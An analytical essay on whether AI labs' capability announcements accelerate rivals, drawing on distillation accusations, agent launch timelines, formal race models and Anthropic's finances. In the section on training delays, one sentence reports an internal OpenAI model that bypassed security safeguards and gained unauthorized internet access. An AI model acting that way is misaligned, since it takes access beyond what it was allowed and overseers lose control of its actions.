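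Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026). They said the companies reached the models partly through a grey market of proxies, which hid who was using them. The agencies listed agentic functions among the skills that DeepSeek copied, and reported that StepFun used Claude and GPT data to improve its model's coding and agentic functions. They also reported that MiniMax both distilled from Claude Code and used it for its own programming. Programming with a released agent is a separate way for a rival to benefit from it.

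They also accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. If that is right, Moonshot collected the data and trained on it within 73 days, since Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and Cloutier and colleagues were already assessing Kimi K3 on 21 August.

The agencies concluded that distillation makes development "significantly shorter", but gave no figure. In one list, they also say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the sources they name include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and R1 was released in January 2025, before the collection period ended. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error is a reason to treat the details with some care.

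China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as common practice, pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Neither reply addressed the claims about particular companies. Distilling a model is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms.

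Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own answer, but the second fits better with Reuters' observation that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for large amounts of computing power.

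Toning down announcements would do little to prevent distillation. A developer can instead limit who gets access, hide the model's reasoning, or look for suspicious accounts. The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

### How long do copies take?

Anthropic was the first of the three largest American developers to launch an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and the first to launch one that programmers run from the command line. Both times, Google and OpenAI released similar products within about four months.

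| Agent | Developer | First public launch | Days after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Anthropic | 22 October 2024, public beta | – |
| Project Mariner | Google | 11 December 2024, prototype for selected testers | 50 |
| Operator | OpenAI | 23 January 2025, for top-tier US subscribers | 93 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 24 February 2025, preview | – |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | 16 April 2025, open source | 51 |
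| Gemini CLI | Google | 25 June 2025, open-source preview | 121 |

OpenAI and Google were almost certainly building computer-use agents before Anthropic launched its own, so the computer-use times in the last column don't show how long it takes to copy Anthropic. Press reports in February 2024, eight months before Anthropic's launch, described OpenAI working on an agent that would take over a user's device. Google can't have started from nothing after the launch either, because four days later reporters had learned that it planned to preview a browser-using agent in December, which it then did.

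Imitation is more plausible for the coding agents. A command-line agent is mostly scaffold, and a good team with a strong model could write a first version in 51 days. But the idea wasn't new either, since programmers had been using an open-source tool called Aider in much the same way since 2023. Perhaps OpenAI and Google had the parts ready and saw from Claude Code that programmers liked this form. If so, Claude Code did speed them up, but more through its popularity as a product than through its announcement.

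A short gap between two developers' launches can wrongly suggest that the first sped up development of the second. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra. Two days is too little time to train a frontier model, so OpenAI could at most have changed Astra's launch date in response. An announcement may also have sped up a rival that launched much later, because a rival that took four months might otherwise have taken a year.

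Estimates of how far whole models trail have the same weakness, though they give a better idea of how long a lead lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked at models that anyone can download and run. For each, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a broad index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and that score was 93 days old. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

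Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, scored about where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

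Measures that count from public releases probably understate the gap, because a closed model may exist for months before anyone outside the company can use it, as Raschka acknowledges. His figures don't show copying getting steadily faster. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. If the growing publicity around agents had made imitation much easier, the lag might have shrunk, though too much else changed in those years for this to be a real test.

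### Would silence slow anyone down?

The best argument for not worrying about announcements is that rivals would have learned the same things without them. The leading American developers are so close together that they probably have most of the same ideas. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on Epoch's general capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 tied just behind them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If three companies reach similar results within months of one another, none of them can be relying very heavily on the others' launch posts.

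News of a capability can also reach rivals without an announcement. One critic of Anthropic has suggested that OpenAI built ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, which Anthropic was holding back at the time. The critic gave this only about a 30% chance, and OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to build a chatbot. But if it is true, holding Claude back in 2022 failed to prevent the reaction Anthropic wanted to avoid.

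This argument is strong for broad ideas but weaker for specifics. A rumour that Anthropic has large teams of agents working together is much less useful to a rival than knowing that a thousand of them finished an operating system in about eight days. A rumour may also interest an engineer without persuading the board to pay for a similar project. Leaks reach rivals at different times and often contain mistakes, so even an imperfect secret can last a few weeks or months.

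Another participant in the argument over Claude ranked a developer's options by how much each would speed up the field. From least to most, these were building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors find out about, drawing public attention to it with demonstrations, and releasing it with a lot of hype. The order seems right, but the steps probably differ in size. Moving from a quiet release to a loud one adds little if rivals are close behind and already expect the result. But if they doubted that it was possible, the first public demonstration may speed them up more than the release that follows. Work on formal models of races examines in more detail how developers behave when they are unsure who is ahead.

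### The training delay of November 2026

A developer that wants to avoid accelerating the field can also slow its own work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

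A commenter on that post asked whether this was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, though another commenter thought a fake pause would be risky after such a public statement, because an employee might expose it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

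The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's delay. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group estimated that six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought the true figure was slightly higher. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic would keep doing research during the delay and could then start the training run with better methods. Amodei can still be right that the delay is substantial, because one company may lose much of its lead in six weeks while the field as a whole reaches a given level of capability at almost the same time.

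Another of Anthropic's measures came out better in the same modelling. The company said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland projected that if it did so throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The repeated wait interrupts each model's contribution to the next, whereas the pretraining delay happens only once.

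The two-to-three-day figure is for a delay in training, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of staying silent. If Anthropic stayed silent, it would still train on schedule, and any slowdown would have to come from rivals knowing less. That slowdown could be zero if rivals already had the same ideas, or more than three days if an announcement would have saved several companies a month each. Nobody seems to have modelled that case.

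OpenAI and Google also learned from Amodei's essay that Anthropic would not start pretraining its next model before January. They could slow down too, or use the six weeks to get ahead.

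## What do models of technology races say about revealing capabilities?

An announcement can change how careful a rival is as well as how fast it moves. In the best-known models of technology races, developers that learn they are close in capability cut safety to win, while those that learn of a wide gap become more careful. Whether openness is safer on average depends on how much the competitors mind losing and how reliably the more capable one wins.

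### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s, whatever the other teams chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

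A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The largest possible skill gap between teams is µ, which determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team gains at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions, so when µ is 4, the skill gap can be four times as large as that gain. When µ is 0.5, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilful one.

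Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for three cases: teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so each team chooses that level.

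The table gives the results for all three cases. Here x is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap between the top two teams. Where a formula for safety gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

| What teams know | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
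| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Putting numbers into these formulas shows how much information matters.

| Race | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
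| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when developers know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, which the paper describes as a case of an information hazard. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because organizations knew what staff and resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approaches would lead to it. Developers who learn that a competitor's agent works also learn something about their own prospects. In this model, the news could therefore do harm even if it revealed nothing about the competitor's lead.

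Neither private nor public knowledge of capabilities is always safer. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that shrinks like 1/µⁿ as skill becomes more important. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever another team is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only like 1/µ. With two teams at high enmity, doubling µ from 2 to 4 cuts the danger by three quarters if capabilities are private but by a little under half if they are public. At lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer, as the third row shows.

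### A close race and a lopsided one

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, with µ = 1 and e = 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level to that capability divided by 1.5, so the stronger team chooses 0.60 and the weaker one 0.53. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

If both teams learn both figures, the leader sees that the gap is 0.1 and cuts its safety to 0.1/0.5, or 0.20. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the laggard's choice as 1 − e times the leader's, or 0.10. The chance of disaster doubles to 80%.

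Neither team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Both score 0.7, so if the leader took any more care, the laggard could overtake it. The laggard could win by cutting safety slightly further, but its AI would then have only about a 10% chance of succeeding. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 20% chance of an outcome it values half as much, which is worth the same.

If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 instead, revealing them has the opposite effect. With private knowledge, the teams choose safety levels of 0.60 and 0.20, and the chance of disaster is again 40%, because the leader doesn't know how weak its rival is. Once both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader raises its safety to 1.00 and the laggard to 0.50, and there is no chance of disaster. The laggard would have to cut its safety below 0.40 to win, and it would rather have the leader succeed for certain.

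For a leader at 0.9, the break-even gap is 0.3. Publicity makes the leader less careful if the rival is closer than that, and more careful if the rival is further behind. A rival drawn at random will usually be further behind, which is why public knowledge cuts the average danger from 56% to 42% in this setting. But the developers of the best agents have tended to build AI models that score close together, and in this race model, openness does the most harm when the race is close.

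### When the stronger team can lose

In Armstrong's race, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add chance to a race between two states to build a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m sets how strongly the scores determine the winner. When m is 0, each state has an even chance, and as m grows, a win for the higher score approaches certainty, as in Armstrong's model.

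Suppose two competitors are evenly matched and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if m is 1, to 65% if m is 6 and to 99% if m is 50. When m is low, cutting safety improves a competitor's chances so little that neither competitor cuts much. The race therefore generally becomes more dangerous as m rises.

Decisiveness (m) also determines whether secrecy helps. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. As m falls and luck matters more, two competitors that know they are closely matched quickly become more careful, because each gains less from taking risks. A weak competitor that doesn't know its rival's capability keeps cutting corners, and sometimes wins by luck.

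The paper calls this an information hazard only in highly decisive races, but the threshold isn't very high. At m = 6, a developer that gives up a tenth of full safety wins an otherwise even race about two times in three. A race among agent developers could plausibly be that decisive if adding computing power improves models predictably, but is less likely to be if progress depends on new ideas. Nobody has measured m for AI.

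The effect of revealing capabilities can also change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States then spent heavily and worried less about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a race and secrecy is better near the end. But an announcement can make a race more decisive by showing that an approach works, which gives rivals more reason to cut corners as well as telling them where they stand.

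Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong's model, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. Their model gives the winner's safety a weight γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. If the weights are equal, each competitor bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and so takes less care. When competitors know nothing about their capabilities and enmity is 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the safety level by 45%, provided it started below 1. This version fits agents better, since a company in third place can still release an agent that does damage.

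In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading laboratories published capability results and still invested in safety, contrary to what Armstrong's model predicts. They thought the reason was uncertainty about progress. That could explain it, but laboratories have other reasons to invest in safety, such as customers who want reliable products. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warned readers against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

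### Do laggards really relax?

Both models reassuringly predict that a competitor that knows it is far behind will stop taking risks. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to use this in 1957, when he boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages" in the hope that the Americans would give up competing. The US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40. By 1965 it had produced more than 1,000.

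Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the lack of proof. They argue that the Americans, without proof, acted like a weak competitor in the private case, and that a credible demonstration might have prevented the build-up. A simpler explanation is that a country afraid of its enemy tries harder when it thinks it is losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In that model, a state that is behind holds off until it catches up if it is weak or the rivalry is only moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap raises the danger when enmity is high.

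An experiment also gives some reason for doubt. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Among the 338 people analysed, those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and participants were more likely to choose it after their opponent had.

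The finding about opponents is fairly solid, but the one about race position is shaky because it was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Neither preregistered hypothesis held up, so these results come from searching the data afterwards. The experiment also didn't compare open races with secret ones. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people calm down when they see they are losing.

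### Announcing progress to put a rival off

In these race models, capabilities either become known or stay hidden, but economists have also studied companies that choose what to reveal. Kocourek found in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* that a company gains from revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. The company hopes to persuade the rival that catching up isn't worth the money. The same news can also encourage the rival by showing that the goal is achievable. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a model by Shao and colleagues that includes both effects. In that model, companies announce a milestone when the news would discourage rivals more than it would encourage them.

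Drug companies provide some of the best evidence, because clinical trials leave public records. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies invested less in treatments for a group of diseases after a strong rival disclosed that it had started an early trial in that group, and more after a weak rival did. If AI developers respond the same way, an announcement from the leading developer might lead others to invest less, while one from a developer in fourth place would lead them to invest more.

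Revealing a lead in agents seems unlikely to discourage rivals, though. A drug company that falls behind can switch to a different disease, but the big AI developers are all building general models, and second place still earns a lot of money. A developer would need a very large lead to make rivals give up, and rivals have usually been only months behind.

Competition also affects whether companies disclose anything. In *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, another study of the drug industry, a competitor's approval made a company 13% less likely to report its own trial results. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds in a model that very large rewards for winning can lead companies to hide intermediate discoveries, which slows innovation. Economists usually count slower innovation as a loss, but someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might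 count it as a benefit, at least if the hidden discoveries aren't about safety.

### Races without a finish line

Agent developers earn money from each version, and a company that falls behind can keep selling, so they aren't competing for a single prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation more closely. Two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

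If that risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high, they can slow to the pace of safety research without outside enforcement, because each has too much to lose. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Secrecy matters most at these intermediate levels. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm uses a new model internally for a fixed time before releasing it, and that its rival can't see it until then. A firm could therefore pretend to hold back while secretly racing. If firms doing safety research advance at half of top speed, a firm that races for six months instead gains a lead equal to three months of work at top speed. If the secret period is long enough, cheating becomes worthwhile and restraint breaks down. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before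 release, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR follow it.

This is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's advice, because the two models treat timing differently. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to judge how hard they must compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so they can also use information to detect a firm that abandons restraint. Even then, racing remains stable however short the delay, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

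This argument favours disclosing unreleased models to rivals or evaluators. It does little to support launch campaigns, because rivals can already test an agent that is on sale. Anthropic or OpenAI also would not need to launch a product to show the other that it had paused a training run.

The model has only two firms, but publicity may do more harm by attracting new ones. In Armstrong's race with e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public. Moving from private to public knowledge of capabilities changes the risk much less. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise found a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching their goal has negative expected value. But competition can have the opposite effect, since Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026),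 in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may delay a launch to learn from rivals' experiments.

### Warnings that reveal a lead

In Ding's own model, which was motivated by Anthropic's warning about Mythos, a single laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish the proof. Publishing lets others defend themselves, for example by patching software. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so publishing also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, and a rival may speed up in response. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often.

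In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and a rival will speed up only if it thinks the laboratory it faces is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Advanced laboratories publish 18% of their findings as warnings and the others publish 28%, so exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. If the reward for publishing rises enough, advanced laboratories publish a third of their findings, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings increase the risk.

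The most useful result concerns a laboratory whose only reward for publishing a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory will publish only if the defensive benefit outweighs the danger from a faster rival. That reasoning fails when the laboratory gains something else from the warning, and Ding includes publicity among the gains that can have this effect. So a developer that wins customers with its warnings has a reason to publish some that do more harm than good, even if they are entirely true.

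In the example, giving laboratories the option of reporting privately to defenders instead of issuing a public warning makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. With that option, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. This assumes that the rival never learns of the private reports, but rumours can be enough to set off a response. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, within days of hearing of an outside breakthrough.

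### Exaggeration and know-how

Ding assumes that laboratories can prove what they publish, and in the older race models public information is true by assumption. But a company announcing an agent has reasons to overstate what the agent can do, and may also have reasons to understate it. *Caught up in the AI rat race* describes both possibilities in what public companies tell investors about AI. Exaggerating a released agent is unlikely to mislead rivals for long, because they can subscribe and try it. Belief in the missile gap lasted for years partly because the United States had no such way to check the Soviet arsenal. Claims about an unreleased agent are closer to that case, since a rival may have to decide whether to speed up before it can check them.

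The more serious omission for agentic products is the know-how that announcements can pass on. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, learning about a rival does not change a team's own capability, and Ding deliberately leaves technical instructions out of the warnings. Economists have long known that a disclosure can both reveal capability and pass on know-how. Anton and Yao's *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* studied inventors who show their strength through disclosures that also help their competitors.

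Armstrong's formulas give a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the lopsided race above, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, openness cut the chance of disaster from 40% to zero. Suppose the leader's announcement also reveals enough about its scaffold to raise the laggard to 0.6 before either team chooses its safety level. The gap shrinks to 0.3, the leader's safety falls to 0.6, and the chance of disaster returns to 40%. If the laggard reaches 0.8, the chance is 80%. In this example, closing half the gap cancels the benefit of openness, and closing more of it makes openness worse than secrecy. A developer could avoid this by publishing its agent's scores without revealing how the agent was built.

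Know-how can also be useful in bargaining. *The IAEA Solution* models rivals developing risky technologies, where a laggard agrees to stay out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A developer that has already published its methods can't offer them in such a deal.

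## Does the money that publicity brings in pay for safety or for faster development?

At Anthropic, most of the money seems to pay for computing power, and the company doesn't appear to have published how much goes to safety. One argument for raising the money anyway is that publicity sells agents, sales pay for frontier models, and a company needs both customers and frontier models to do the most useful safety research and to influence policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's aim as showing that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". The argument could fail because a good agent may sell without publicity, investors rather than customers may be paying for the models, or a company may earn a lot and spend little of it on safety.

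### What sells agents

Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a blog post from the investors at inter.capital. Publicity could explain that growth, but so could programmers recommending the tool to one another.

Anthropic's securities filings suggest that publicity matters less than the revenue argument assumes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September 2026. On the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so if the figure covers all customers, roughly three quarters of its sales came from customers it already had a year earlier. They could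 judge a new model by using it, and an email would have been enough to tell them about it.

Growth also slowed after some of Anthropic's best-publicized launches. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third, although Fable 5 came out in June and Fable 5.1 in September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to quality, because users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He notes in *AI #192* (2026) that growth picked up again after Opus 5.5. If he is right, publicity brings some sales forward and wins some new customers, but it can't make up for a weaker model.

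### Who pays for the models

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it added third-quarter results. The first-quarter figures below come from subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
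| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing power rented under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. Some of the donated money may go to outside safety groups, depending on which charities donors choose.

The net loss is much larger, at $104 billion for the nine months, but most of it is an accounting loss. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports on the filings, including one that attributes $72.4 billion of the half-year loss to the company's rising valuation rather than to money it spent.

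Customers have so far paid for most of Anthropic's models, which fits the revenue argument. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that interest on this money came to $1.1 billion in half a year, more than the operating loss.

Future models are different, because Anthropic has committed to spending far more than it earns today. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total about $68 billion, not quite enough to cover those commitments, let alone salaries. Anthropic projects $451.6 billion of these costs by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year on average.

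Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have made no such promises. According to Kedrosky, about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and they can cut back whenever they like. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that a fall in demand would put the company's margins under great pressure.

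Anthropic has already committed much of its future income, so it has to keep selling to pay its bills. This weakens the argument that revenue gives a careful company more freedom. If a launch went badly in 2028, the company could respond by promoting the next agent harder or releasing it sooner, and caution would be harder financially than it was when Anthropic was small.

### How much goes to safety?

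Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, informing the public and advocating regulation. He gave no number, and either five or thirty per cent could be called substantial.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. This is some evidence for the last step of the revenue argument, since a company can reassign skilled model-builders to safety only if it has hired them. But without the size of the teams before and after, we can't tell what share of staff works on safety.

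Even if a developer published the share of its revenue that it spends on safety, the effect of publicity would also depend on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose publicity brings Anthropic an extra $1 billion and the company spends 10% of it on safety. (The percentages here are invented.) If the buyers would otherwise have paid a rival that spends 2% on safety, the industry's safety spending rises by $80 million and its other spending falls by the same amount. If they would otherwise not have bought AI at all, safety spending rises by $100 million and other spending by $900 million. To keep overall risk from rising in that case, each dollar of safety spending would have to reduce risk at least nine times as much as each dollar of other spending increases it.

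That second case is a little unfair to Anthropic, because running a model for customers costs a lot and doesn't make the next one more capable. Still, the revenue argument is much stronger when publicity draws customers from careless rivals than when it persuades new people to buy agents. A company whose sales have grown twelvefold in a year is probably doing a good deal of both, winning customers from rivals and bringing in new buyers.

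The average share of spending that goes to safety could also be a poor guide to how a company would spend extra income. A company might spend 10% of its budget on safety but put nearly all of any extra income into computing power, perhaps because it has already hired the safety researchers it wants. This is plausible because the commitments in the filings are substantially all for computing and infrastructure. Some of that computing power will go to safety research, but OpenAI did not keep its promise to give one safety team a fifth of its computing power, which is a reason to want figures on how much safety research receives.

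The filings support the claim that customers pay for frontier models, but they don't include a safety figure, so they can't show that more sales lead to more safety. People who make the revenue argument are asking outsiders to trust Anthropic on that link, which is the most important part of the argument. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by publishing how much money, staff time and computing power it devotes to safety each year, using a definition of safety work that excludes work that mainly makes products more useful.

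### Karnofsky's case against hype

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, advised AI companies in February 2023 to avoid "unnecessary hype and acceleration". In *What AI companies can do today to help* (Karnofsky, 2023), he argued that the world wasn't ready for AI powerful enough to transform it. He thought more time would let people understand the risks better and let work on alignment, security and safety standards get past its early stages. He also feared that too much money arriving too fast would produce many incautious companies racing each other.

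Karnofsky's last worry is the most direct answer to the revenue argument, which covers only the money a careful company earns. He also counted the money its publicity attracts to everyone else. An investor who reads that agents can build an operating system may buy shares in Anthropic, or may fund a start-up with no safety team.

By default, he thought that "the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers" a laboratory put out, the better. He suggested that companies set up a process, perhaps with advisory boards or internal task forces, for deciding whether to publish a breakthrough or launch a product that might add to the hype. He also suggested that they choose investors and employees who would accept unprofitable decisions, and warn them early that such decisions might come. When a company said it was acting for humanity, he often asked himself whether a company that simply wanted to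 sell things would have made the same choice. Readers would be unable to tell from most launch posts which motive was behind them.

Karnofsky considered the reply that hype helps society see what is coming, but worried that hype gives people a skewed picture, because AI's dangers are much harder to grasp than its power. Someone who hears only about the power may conclude that "people like me" should be the ones to build it. He also expected companies to make AI misbehaviour look fixed when it wasn't, so people might draw the wrong lesson even from visible failures.

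Others thought in 2023 that it was too late to worry about hype because ChatGPT was already widely used. Karnofsky replied that investment still had "tons of room" to grow, and he was certainly right. Anthropic's commitments alone now come to about $900 billion. This doesn't prove that demonstrations attracted the money, since useful products would have attracted a lot of it anyway.

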